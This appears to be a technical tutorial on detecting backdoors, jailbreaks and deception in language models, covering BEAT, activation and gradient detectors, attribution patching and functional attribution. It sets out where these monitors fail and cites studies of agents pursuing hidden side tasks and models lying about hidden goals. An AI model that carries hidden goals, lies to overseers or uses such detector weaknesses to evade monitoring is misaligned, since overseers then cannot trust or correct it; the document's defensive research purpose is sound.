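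*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAT, a detector that uses resampling to find backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. When the trigger is present, the model complies with any harmful request, so a detector has no fixed malicious sentence to look for. Without the trigger, the model refuses harmful requests in similar ways, so BEAT checks whether those refusals disappear.

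The detector uses a fixed harmful request as a probe, such as one for a program to hack into a government database. It samples several answers to the probe alone, then several to the probe followed by the user's input. It converts roughly the first ten words of each answer into a vector that represents their meaning. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two groups, which is the least total movement needed to turn one group of vectors into the other. Suppose all ten answers to the probe alone are refusals, but eight of ten comply when the user's input is added. If all refusals have the same vector and compliant answers lie at a distance of 0.8 from it, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With an ordinary input, nearly all the answers are still refusals, so the score is close to 0.

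Yi and colleagues tested BEAT with eight attacks and three models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could access only through its interface. The average AUROC was above 0.996. BEAT also detected popular jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training without a backdoor, with an average AUROC above 0.96. These results are impressive for text-only access, but the test favours BEAT because its users know which behaviour the trigger changes and can use a probe that the model consistently refuses.

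Detection is much harder without a suspicious input to test. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method that feeds each output back to the model as its next input. The method assumes that a backdoor stays dormant on most ordinary inputs and activates only in certain conversation states, which the loop may eventually reach. The study compares the loop with sending the same prompt repeatedly, using 20 prompts on a clean and a backdoored version of each of six models, and argues that the loop better exposes backdoors that depend on context. However, finding nothing doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the conversation may never have reached a state that activates it.

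### Where these detectors fail

An abnormal answer may look ordinary. When a quirky model answers "false" to 23 + 45 = 90 under Bob's rule, the answer is correct, so a monitor has no error to detect. ConfGuard also can't flag answers of ten tokens or fewer. BEAT avoids this problem by checking the model's response to a probe instead of its answer to the user, but this works only if the trigger affects refusals. If a trigger makes a model write slightly insecure code but the model still refuses harmful requests, its responses to the probe will not change.

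Some triggers are meanings with no fixed wording. Keenan and colleagues list triggers for language models that range from single phrases to combinations of phrases and whole concepts. ONION, an older defence that Wang and colleagues describe, deletes each word in turn and checks whether the text becomes much more natural. It may find a rare code word, but if a backdoor responds to any criticism of a certain company, no single word stands out. The method behind STRIP has to disturb the ordinary content while leaving the trigger alone, which is difficult here because the same words carry both. Rephrasing the criticism keeps the trigger, but it also keeps the content that a normal answer depends on, so neither a backdoored answer nor a normal one need change. Replacing enough words to change a normal answer will probably remove the criticism too.

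Images can pose a similar problem. Gao and colleagues trained a backdoor that turned seven classes, including cats and dogs, into "horse" but had little effect on ships and trucks. The attack depends on both the trigger and the animal or vehicle pictured, which blending can hide. The entropies of triggered and clean images still differed overall, but Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP appears ineffective against this attack unless the defender has triggered examples to compare.

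The perturbation can also destroy the trigger. One attack, WaNet, slightly warps the entire image instead of adding a patch. In tests by Guo and colleagues, STRIP did no better than guessing against WaNet, while SCALE-UP did well. This may be because SCALE-UP brightens the image, which leaves its geometry intact, while STRIP blends an unwarped picture over the warped one. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure which perturbation will preserve it. Trying many kinds improves the odds but adds queries, and TeCo needs up to 75 for a single image.

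## Building a detector from activations

A detector with activation access doesn't have to guess which edit of an input will preserve a trigger. The model computes its activations anyway as it handles the input, so one ordinary run supplies all the data. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose which layers and token positions to read.
2. Run the model on the trusted set and record the activations there.
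3. Fit a model of normal to the recorded activations, usually one per layer.
4. Score each new input by how far its activations depart from that model.
5. Combine the layers' scores into one.
6. Flag the input if the combined score exceeds a threshold.

### Choosing what to record

Each layer of a language model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. Most detectors use the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its results. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token after each of the 32 layers, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million numbers.

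A detector can reduce the activations to one vector per layer by averaging over all tokens or by keeping only the last token's vector. Averaging dilutes anything that happens on just a few tokens. The last token's vector is the only one that can include information from the whole text, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) compared reading activations at the last token with averaging them over tokens. They paired their detector with a guard model, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the pair caught 44.8% of unsafe conversations when the detector read the guard's last token, and 39.3% when it averaged over tokens. When the detector read a model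 without the safety fine-tuning, the choice made almost no difference. Feng and colleagues attribute the guard's result partly to its training, which based the safe-or-unsafe decision on the last token.

The right layer is harder to choose. EleutherAI plotted the activations of a quirky Mistral model on questions about city populations. At layer 1, the activations formed clusters that matched none of the distinctions under study, but at layer 16, Alice's and Bob's cases were clearly separated. On a sentiment task, the two were still mixed at layer 16 and had separated only a little by layer 28. An operator who has no known anomalies can't compare layers this way, so recording several is safer.

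### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest model of normal consists of the mean μ of the trusted activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair. The Mahalanobis distance of a new vector x is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For a single activation, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean, the score used earlier for the mail filter. Now take two uncorrelated activations with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The formula becomes

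D(x) = √(x₁²/4 + x₂²/0.25)

The point (3, 0) scores √(9/4) = 1.5, and the point (0, 2) scores √(4/0.25) = 4. The second point scores higher, even though it is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, because the second activation has a standard deviation of 0.5 and almost never reaches 2. The first activation has a standard deviation of 2, so a value of 3 is common.

The covariances matter when activations move together. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Then (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1 and (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9, although both values in each point are two standard deviations from their means. Rescaling a unit doesn't change the distance. When h1 is doubled in the mail filter, for example, its standard deviation doubles too.

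The distance misses the anomaly described earlier, in the product of three activations, because a mean and a covariance matrix describe activations only individually and in pairs.

The distance can also hide a large change in one direction among ordinary variation in thousands of others. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a typical input lies about √d from the mean, where d is the number of activations, or about 64 for d = 4,096. An input that departs by ten standard deviations in one direction and is otherwise typical scores 64.8, and about 13% of normal inputs would score at least that high.

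### More activations than trusted examples

The formula uses the inverse of Σ, which exists only if the trusted activations vary in every direction. The activations from a thousand trusted inputs can vary in at most 999 directions around their mean. With 4,096 activations per input, the measured variance is zero in more than 3,000 directions, and the formula would have to divide by zero.

One remedy, shrinkage, mixes the measured covariance matrix with a much simpler one:

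Σ̂ = (1 − λ)Σ + λ(tr(Σ)/d)I

Here tr(Σ)/d is the average variance, I is the identity matrix, and λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose three activations have variances of 4, 0.25 and 0, so the average is 1.42. With λ = 0.1, the third variance becomes 0.14. If the third activation was 0 on every trusted input and is now 1, it contributes a distance of 2.7. Without shrinkage, the calculation would divide by zero. A smaller λ would increase this distance. The Ledoit-Wolf method, a common version of shrinkage, estimates λ from the data.

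The other remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the trusted activations vary most, and the detector measures distance only along those. *TrajGuard* (2026), a method for detecting jailbreaks, applies PCA first and then shrinkage. The detector can miss an anomaly that lies in a direction PCA has discarded. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, a detector that kept only the first direction would give (0, 2) a score of 0. On the quirky Mistral models, EleutherAI's PCA version did worse on average than the full distance.

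A detector can also ignore the covariances and divide each activation's deviation by its own standard deviation. This takes far fewer examples, but it gives (2, 2) and (2, −2) the same score.

### Combining layers and setting the threshold

Scores from different layers may be on different scales. Suppose held-out trusted inputs average 60 at one layer, with a standard deviation of 2, and 80 at another, with a standard deviation of 10. A new input scores 68 at the first layer and 90 at the second. The raw increase is larger at the second layer, but it is only 1 standard deviation, compared with 4 at the first. The detector can average these to get 2.5 or take the maximum, 4. The maximum is more sensitive to an anomaly that appears in only one layer, but each layer added to it is another chance of a false alarm.

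Combining layers can help a great deal. On the population questions, EleutherAI's detectors had an average AUROC of 0.635 on single layers, while the combined score separated Alice from Bob perfectly. Some methods first discard layers that contribute mostly noise. *DUP* (2025), a backdoor defence, aggregates distances over a limited number of top layers. *TrajGuard* uses known jailbreaks to select eight layers, but an operator looking for unknown anomalies wouldn't have such examples.

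The threshold should be set using trusted inputs that were not used to fit the model of normal activations. The fitted mean and covariance match the inputs they were computed from better than they match new ones, so those inputs score too low. With 500 held-out inputs, a threshold at the fifth-highest score gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. Keenan and colleagues also suggest an adaptive threshold based on running statistics of the incoming scores. Such a threshold can follow harmless drift, but it could also adapt to a slow increase in anomalies.

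### Other models of normal

A single mean and covariance matrix suits activations that form one cloud. If the trusted set mixes code, letters in French and arithmetic, the activations may form three clouds, with the overall mean in the empty space between them. The detector in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) fits a separate mean and covariance matrix to each harmless dataset and measures the distance to the nearest one. It then subtracts the distance to the nearest malicious dataset, so it also needs examples of attacks.

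The local outlier factor compares how isolated a new point is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbours are, without assuming anything about the overall shape of the trusted data. A simplified version divides the new point's average distance from its neighbours by those neighbours' average distance from their own neighbours.

Suppose a single activation takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on one kind of trusted input, and 10, 12, 14 and 16 on another. A new value of 1.3 is on average 1.05 from its two nearest neighbours, 0.3 and 0.2. Those two values are on average only 0.125 from their own two nearest neighbours, so the ratio of the two averages is 8.4. A new value of 17 has a ratio of only 0.8, because points in its group are normally far apart. The Mahalanobis distance instead gives 17 the higher score, about 1.6 compared with about 0.8 for 1.3.

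The full method uses a smoothed distance, and the detector has to store all the trusted activations instead of a summary. The method also assumes that the trusted set contains several examples of every normal kind of input. A harmless input of a rare kind has no close neighbours and will score high.

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input into fewer numbers and rebuild the input from them. If it is trained on trusted activations, it should rebuild similar ones well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as the anomaly score. Suppose the second of two trusted activations is always twice the first. A linear autoencoder can then compress each pair into one number. It rebuilds (1, 2) exactly but turns (2, −1) into (0, 0), an error of 2.2. However, it also rebuilds (100, 200) exactly, even if no trusted activation ever exceeded 3. This method relies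 on abnormal mechanisms breaking the patterns of the trusted activations rather than following them to extreme values.

Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Johnston and colleagues counted how many features were active on a new input but had never been active on the trusted set. If an input activates 50 features and four of them are new, it scores 4. The method assumes that the dictionary has a feature for whatever is abnormal. Johnston and colleagues trained theirs on the base model, before the fine-tuning that made the model quirky, so the dictionary may have lacked features that the fine-tuning introduced.

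The choice of score mattered less than one might expect. Across datasets and layers, Johnston and colleagues found that the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the feature count. In a later update, EleutherAI tried a normalising flow, a network that converts a complicated distribution into a simple one. Mahalanobis distances performed almost the same on the converted activations as on the originals. The distance between the centres of Alice's and Bob's activations, relative to the overall spread, predicted success better than the choice of score did. These results suggest starting with the Mahalanobis distance and focusing on choosing what to record.

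### Learning from the whole test batch

An offline detector can also look for directions in which activations vary more on the test inputs than on the trusted ones. The quantum entropy score, the best detector in Johnston and colleagues' experiments, first rescales all activations so that the trusted ones have a variance of 1 in every direction. It then finds the direction in which the rescaled test batch varies most.

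Suppose half the batch consists of anomalies that all shift by three standard deviations in one direction, which we take as the first rescaled axis. The batch's variance is then 1 + (0.5 × 0.5 × 3²) = 3.25 in that direction and 1 in every other. Test inputs at (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a Mahalanobis distance of 3, but a score based only on the first axis gives them 3 and 0. The quantum entropy score is a compromise between the two, counting every direction but giving more weight to the one with excess variance.

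The method depends on the batch containing many anomalies that shift the activations in a common direction. If only 1% of the batch were anomalous, the variance would rise to 1.09, which is easy to mistake for chance. EleutherAI points out that the offline advantage may disappear if there are more kinds of anomaly than examples, since each example could then be of a new kind.

Harmless changes produce excess variance too. On the population questions at layer 16, the leading direction separated Alice from Bob, but the second separated the easy trusted questions from the hard normal ones. If the difference in difficulty had been larger, the score might have mainly reflected difficulty instead.

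### Unusual activations without an unusual reason

All of these scores measure whether activations look unusual, so a new topic, language or format can cause a false alarm, as the message with 40 links did in the mail filter.

For their benchmark, Feng and colleagues trained guard models on a deliberately narrow set of conversations, then tested them on one familiar and seven unfamiliar kinds of unsafe conversation, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about failed software calls. They set each threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the base model, the guard alone caught an average of 38.8% of unsafe conversations across the eight test sets. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the averages work out to 31% without the distance and 38% with it.

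Feng and colleagues also translated safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 Swahili examples to the data that defined normal reduced this to 7.6%, with no loss in the average detection rate. This is an easy repair once an operator has noticed the problem and checked that the inputs are harmless. However, the benchmark has no unsafe conversations in Swahili, so it doesn't test whether the repaired detector would miss them.

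The activations in this benchmark come from the guard, not from the monitored model that wrote the answers. An operator could therefore use the method with access only to the monitored model's outputs, but it would then be a behavioural detector of unusual conversations.

The opposite error occurs when an abnormal mechanism produces familiar activations. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give a hostile reply whenever a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance and an autoencoder score did little better than guessing, plausibly because every harmless prompt also contained a biography, so an engineer's didn't stand out. EleutherAI found that detectors also failed on some tasks where Llama 3.1 8B was unmistakably quirky, and concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalies that these methods would not reliably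 detect.

In Feng and colleagues' benchmark, even the guard that used the Mahalanobis distance caught only 1.8% of the answers containing insecure code. The researchers suggest that a network's activations can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training. An attacker can also make a model's activations look normal.

### Probes trained on labelled examples

A supervised probe is a small classifier that learns from activations labelled as normal or abnormal. The most common kind, a linear probe, computes

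p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is near 1 for abnormal examples and near 0 for normal ones. Suppose that w = (0, 2) and b = −2. In the example with variances of 4 and 0.25, the probe gives (0, 2) a probability of 0.88. It gives (30, 0) only 0.12, although the Mahalanobis distance of that point is 15. If the first activation merely reflects the topic, the probe has avoided a false alarm. If a new kind of anomaly changes the first activation, the probe will miss it, because nothing in the labelled examples made that direction relevant.

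*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) was an early investigation of such probes in backdoored language models. Johnston and colleagues applied the idea to the quirky models, training a probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. It separated Alice from Bob much less well than Anthropic's probes separated the cases they were tested on. The two experiments may have tested for different things, since Bob follows a faulty rule and has no intention to deceive.

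Later work found that probes depend heavily on their training examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that existing deception probes raised false alarms on honest answers. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception increased the AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind in hindsight increased it by 0.108. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception they fear and train probes for those. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and traced the probes' fragility to narrow training data. After Kumar added more styles of text to the training data, probes on the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models reached average AUROCs of about 0.98 on styles absent from that data.

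In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) relied on breadth instead of matching, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They labelled each transcript by whether the assistant's last answer contained a statement the assistant had reason to believe was false. In many transcripts, a user asks a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies truthfully or not. Their most powerful probe is a small transformer that reads six layers at every token of the final exchange.

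The probes were then tested on a different task, catching AI agents that carried out a hidden side task while doing ordinary work with software tools. After each tool call, the detector adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It supplies the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and uses the difference between the probe's two scores. The agent never chooses an answer, so it can't defeat the test simply by lying. But the detector has to run the agent's model on the added question and answers, so it needs query access as well as activation access.

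On 700 runs in 14 settings from a test called SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language-model monitor that read only the agent's actions. On 3,140 runs from a second test, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. Detection on SHADE-Arena improved as the probes received more training data.

These are strong results on unfamiliar tasks, but the margins over the text monitors are small, and the comparison slightly favors the probes. The monitors couldn't read the agent's system prompt or its reasoning, while the activations could carry information from its instructions. The scoring limits this advantage because steps taken before an agent began its side task counted as normal, so a probe that only detected a secret instruction would have raised false alarms on those steps.

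Another experiment compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one honestly and the other lying. The transcripts had the same structure once the researchers removed the reasoning, but the probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that an earlier team had found probes ineffective in this setting, so the broader data and larger probes may explain the better result.

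Most of the training transcripts are artificial, and only 5.5% contain any reasoning. The agents in the side-task tests misbehaved because they were told to, so their activations may differ from those of a model that misbehaves unprompted. On BashArena's long runs, general versions of the added question produced false alarms, and Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically whether the agent had worked towards a hidden side task. To ask such a specific question, an operator would need to know in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

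## Building a detector from gradients

Activations record everything the network computed for an input, including results that had no effect on the answer, such as the guard's screen in the second vault model. Gradients measure how much the answer depended on each result. A detector that uses both can disregard an unfamiliar activation that didn't affect the answer.

### What to differentiate

The designer of a detector first has to choose the number whose gradient it will compute. For the mail filter, a convenient score is the spam logit minus the not-spam logit, which equals 2h1 − 0.5h2. The score is 1 for the message with two links from someone who has written once before.

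| Gradient with respect to | In the mail filter | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1.75 for links, −2.5 for earlier messages | An interface that returns input gradients |
| Activations | 2 for h1, −0.5 for h2 | Access to the layers |
| Weights | 4 for the weight from links to h1, and one number for each other weight | Access to the layers and to every weight's gradient |

A company could return input gradients and keep the inside of its network private. These gradients show which parts of an input the answer is sensitive to, and defenders also use them to search for triggers in a model at rest. But they don't show what the network computed on the way to the answer. Weight gradients contain the most detail but are the hardest to handle, because each input to Llama 3.1 8B produces about eight billion numbers that a detector has to condense.

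Software computes all three kinds in a backward pass, which starts from the score and works back through the layers. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates that this takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. Training needs only the weight gradients, so anyone building a detector that uses the others has to set the software to keep them.

The simplest feature to take from a gradient is its norm, or length. A gradient of (3, 4) has a norm of 5. One feature that Johnston and colleagues define for their detectors is the norm of the gradient for each attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens. The norm measures how sensitive the answer is to that head, but not the direction of that sensitivity or whether the head's activation is unusual. Computing a separate norm for each head can reveal differences that a single norm for the whole network would miss.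 In the vault example, the gradient was (1, 0) on the trusted video and (0, 1) on the tampered one, and both have a norm of 1.

### Attribution patching

A gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change, but a detector usually needs the effect of a realistic one. Activation patching measures this directly by replacing an activation a with another value a′, running the rest of the network again and recording how much the score changes. But every activation needs its own run. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

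Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It assumes that the score changes along a straight line between a and a′:

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × (gradient of the score with respect to a)

If the activation is a vector, the method multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. A detector can apply it as follows:

1. Choose a score, such as the difference between two logits.
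2. Run the model on the new input and record the activations.
3. Run one backward pass to get the score's gradient with respect to each activation.
4. Choose a replacement for each activation, such as its mean over the trusted set.
5. Multiply each difference by its gradient.

Nanda takes the replacements from a second prompt, which requires another forward run. An operator who uses trusted means instead can compute the replacements in advance. Nanda estimates that for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, the shortcut is about 30,000 times faster than separately patching every attention head at every position.

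Suppose the mail filter receives four links from someone who has written once before, so that h1 = 3 and h2 = 3. The score is 4.5. If the trusted means are 1 and 2, the estimated effects are:

- replacing h1: (1 − 3) × 2 = −4
- replacing h2: (2 − 3) × −0.5 = 0.5

Most of the evidence for "spam" therefore comes from the unusually high value of h1.

In the vault, the trusted means are d = 1 and s = 0. Each effect combines how unusual an activation is with how much the prediction responds to it.

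| Video | Activations (d, s) | Gradient | Estimated effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Tampered | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Guard's screen, with the model that ignores s | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |

The tampered video stands out, and the guard's screen no longer causes a false alarm.

Johnston and colleagues applied attribution patching to the quirky models, and believe they were the first to use it for this kind of detection. Their score is the difference between the logits for "Yes" and "No". In each layer, they estimated the effect on this score of replacing each attention head's activation with its mean, and put the estimates into a vector. They then used these vectors instead of activations in the detectors from the previous section, such as the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. A layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads, so the detector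 models 32 numbers per layer instead of 4,096, and a few hundred trusted inputs can provide a usable covariance matrix.

Another version moves activations to their trusted average only along the ten directions in which they vary most. A third replaces the score by training a probe on a layer to predict the model's answers on the trusted set, then estimating how far changes in earlier layers would reduce the probe's accuracy. Attribution detectors did somewhat worse overall than activation detectors, but they sometimes beat chance where activation detectors did not.

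### When the linear estimate fails

The estimate is exact for the mail filter's logit difference, because that score is a linear function of h1 and h2. It is very inaccurate for the probability of "spam". For the message with four links, replacing h1 lowers this probability from 0.989 to 0.622, a drop of 0.367. Attribution patching predicts a drop of only 0.043, because small changes in h1 barely affect a probability so close to 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* favours the logit difference because the effects of most patches add up roughly linearly in logits but not in probabilities.

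A good score doesn't remove the curvature inside the network. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into two parts:

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is a′ − a, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Most of the error came from how later layers respond to the patch. The curvature of the patched unit's own activation function was almost useless for predicting the error.

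Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the term with H, which takes one more backward pass for each component. In the spam example, the correction raises the predicted drop from 0.043 to 0.13, still far below the true drop of 0.367. One can also move from a to a′ in several equal steps and correct the estimate at each step. With four steps, the predicted drop is 0.35.

The benefit of correction in real networks depends on the task. On Llama 3.1 8B, Zhang and Wang measured the average error for the five most important components, as a share of the range of true effects. A five-step correction reduced this error from 20% to 3.5% when the model had to work out which of two people in a sentence receives an object, but only from 53% to 49% when it had to recall facts. On a smaller model, a single-step correction more than doubled the error on the first task.

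A large correction relative to the original estimate can be a sign that the estimate is unreliable. In the spam example this ratio is about 2, so the estimate should not be trusted. On one small language model, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components were that far off, but an operator can patch only the flagged ones exactly.

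Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses, and found two main causes of these errors. One is saturated attention. If a head gives almost all its attention to one token, a small change has no effect, but a large change may redirect its attention completely. They fix this by recomputing the attention exactly and using gradients only for the layers after it.

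The other cause is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a head raises the score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the estimate exaggerates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass, blocking a different layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results.

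Tests of overall accuracy give mixed results. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two for one robot-control model. Nanda found that the method worked decently for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. That supports Johnston and colleagues' decision to patch individual heads.

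A detector can tolerate some errors that would mislead a researcher trying to explain the network, because it compares estimates for a new input with estimates for trusted inputs. If the method always doubles a certain head's effect, it does so for both the new and the trusted inputs, and the Mahalanobis distance stays the same. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that each component's error tended to recur across prompts for the same task, and that four components accounted for 80% of the total error in GPT-2. But an anomalous input may push the network into a region where the errors are different. The worst case for a detector is an estimate near zero for the component that carries the anomaly.

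Patching one activation at a time can also miss a mechanism that has a substitute. With both the diamond and the screen in place, the original vault model's gradient is (0, 0), so attribution patching predicts no effect. Exact patching also finds no effect unless it resets both activations at once.

### Comparing how losses move

Attribution patching still depends on activations, which an attacker can train a model to disguise. Keenan and colleagues avoid using activations. Their method, functional attribution, measures how far the trusted inputs can explain the model's behaviour on a new input, and flags the input if they explain little.

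The starting point is the influence function, a tool from statistics. It estimates how the loss on one input would change if training had given slightly more weight to an example z:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the weights, ∇φ is the gradient of the loss on the other input, and H is now the Hessian of the total training loss. For a network with a single weight, a curvature of 10 and gradients of 2 and 3 would give an influence of −(2 × 3)/10 = −0.6. Counting z more heavily in training would lower the loss on the other input, which suggests that the model handles the two inputs in a related way. Keenan and colleagues cite evidence that influence can reflect shared mechanisms and not just similar wording. For example, in a transformer that had learned two arithmetic tasks, influence distinguished inputs by the circuit the model used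 to process them.

For a model with eight billion weights, H would have 64 billion billion entries. It usually has no inverse either, because the loss stays flat when the weights move in certain directions. Keenan and colleagues therefore use a recent alternative, the Bayesian influence function, which replaces the formula with a covariance:

influence = −Cov[ℓ(z; w), φ(w)]

The covariance runs over many slightly different versions of the weights w. Keenan and colleagues describe this as jiggling the parameters and watching how the loss on each input moves. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, a change that damages it raises both losses. Invented losses for four perturbed copies of a model show the idea:

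| Copy | Trusted input | New clean input | New anomalous input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Correlation with the trusted input | | 0.99 | 0.00 |

### Sampling the weights and scoring an input

Purely random changes to the weights could ruin the model, so the method favours versions that stay close to the original and still do well on trusted data. It finds them with noisy gradient steps, a procedure known as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics:

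new w = w − (ε/2)[β∇L(w) + γ(w − w\*)] + √ε η

L is the loss on a set of trusted inputs, w\* is the trained weights, and η is random noise. The term with β moves the weights towards a lower loss, and the term with γ pulls them back towards their trained values. In the experiments on image models, ε was one millionth and γ was 10,000. With these values, each step of the plain formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight and moves the weight 0.5% of the way back to its trained value. Keenan and colleagues use a variant that adapts the step size for each weight.

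The full procedure is:

1. Divide the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which guides the steps, and a reference set.
2. Record the model's prediction for every reference input and every new input.
3. Start from the trained weights and take a noisy gradient step on the sampling set.
4. Compute the loss on every reference and new input, using the recorded predictions as labels, and repeat from step 3.
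5. Correlate each new input's series of losses with that of each reference input.
6. Average the correlations, and flag inputs with a low average.

Influence functions normally use the true labels, but new inputs have none, so the method uses the model's own prediction instead. The prediction is also a better choice. If a trigger makes a model call a ship an airplane, the loss for "airplane" depends on the mechanism that responds to the trigger, while the loss for "ship" would measure how well the model could have recognised the ship. For a language model, the method uses the average loss on the tokens that the model generated.

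Keenan and colleagues prefer correlation to covariance because the losses on anomalous inputs tend to swing more when the weights change. Doubling the swings doubles the covariance but doesn't change the correlation. In some image tests they instead use a measure of agreement that also penalises differences in the size and average level of the losses, because backdoored images tend to have higher losses.

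Averaging over the whole trusted set can hide a good match when the set covers many classes. Suppose a new picture of an airplane has an average correlation of 0.8 with trusted airplane pictures and 0.1 with each of nine other classes of equal size. The overall average is only 0.17. For image classifiers, the method can instead average within each class and take the highest result, 0.8. An offline version also correlates the test inputs with one another, which can reveal a cluster of anomalies that share a mechanism.

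### Why a hidden mechanism might stand out

The argument for functional attribution depends on the shape of the loss on trusted data. The loss rises quickly when the weights move in some directions, called sharp, and changes little in others, called flat. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism has to lie mainly in flat directions, because one that used sharp directions would disturb normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably expose it.

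To a first approximation, the covariance of two losses is a weighted product of their gradients:

Cov ≈ Σᵢ gᵢg′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the two gradients' components in direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. Flat directions count for more because the sampling can move the weights further along them without raising the loss.

Take two directions with curvatures of 10 and 0, and let β = γ = 1. Their weightings are 1/11 and 1. A trusted input has the gradient (1, 0), a new clean input has (0.9, 0.1), and an anomalous one has (0.1, 1).

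| Input | Product with trusted input | Product with itself | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.091 | 0.091 | 1 |
| Clean | 0.082 | 0.084 | 0.94 |
| Anomalous | 0.009 | 1.001 | 0.03 |

An input's correlation with the trusted input is the product of the two, divided by the geometric mean of each one's product with itself. For the clean input, this is 0.082/√(0.091 × 0.084) = 0.94.

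If normal gradients lay entirely in sharp directions and anomalous ones entirely in flat directions, the correlation between them would be exactly zero. Keenan and colleagues call this assumption too strong. If the trusted input in the example had a gradient of (1, 0.5) and the other gradients stayed the same, its correlation with the clean input would fall to 0.78 and its correlation with the anomalous one would rise to 0.87. The detector would then rate the anomalous input as more normal than the clean one, because the weighting magnifies any overlap in flat directions. A real network has many flat directions, and the overlaps may cancel if the gradients have the same sign in some and opposite signs in others.

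Keenan and colleagues therefore derive a looser condition, under which detection works if the square of the clean correlation divided by the anomalous one is greater than 1. This quantity is about 970 in the original example. They measured it in a network that they first trained to read handwritten digits and then gave a backdoor. The network has about 12,500 weights, few enough to compute the full Hessian.

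The measurements support the direction of the argument. Keenan and colleagues needed the 208 sharpest directions to capture 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean images, and the 1,605 sharpest for backdoored ones. The change in weights that created the backdoor also lay largely in flat directions. But the quantity in their condition was only 1.15, so the predicted correlation was about 7% higher for clean images than for backdoored ones. The real gap is probably larger, because the calculation assumes that gradients never oppose each other, and backdoored gradients agreed with trusted ones less often than clean gradients did. Keenan and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently, and that the approximation behind the formula doesn't strictly hold for neural networks. The theory explains why the method could work, but experiments are needed to show whether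 it works on large models.

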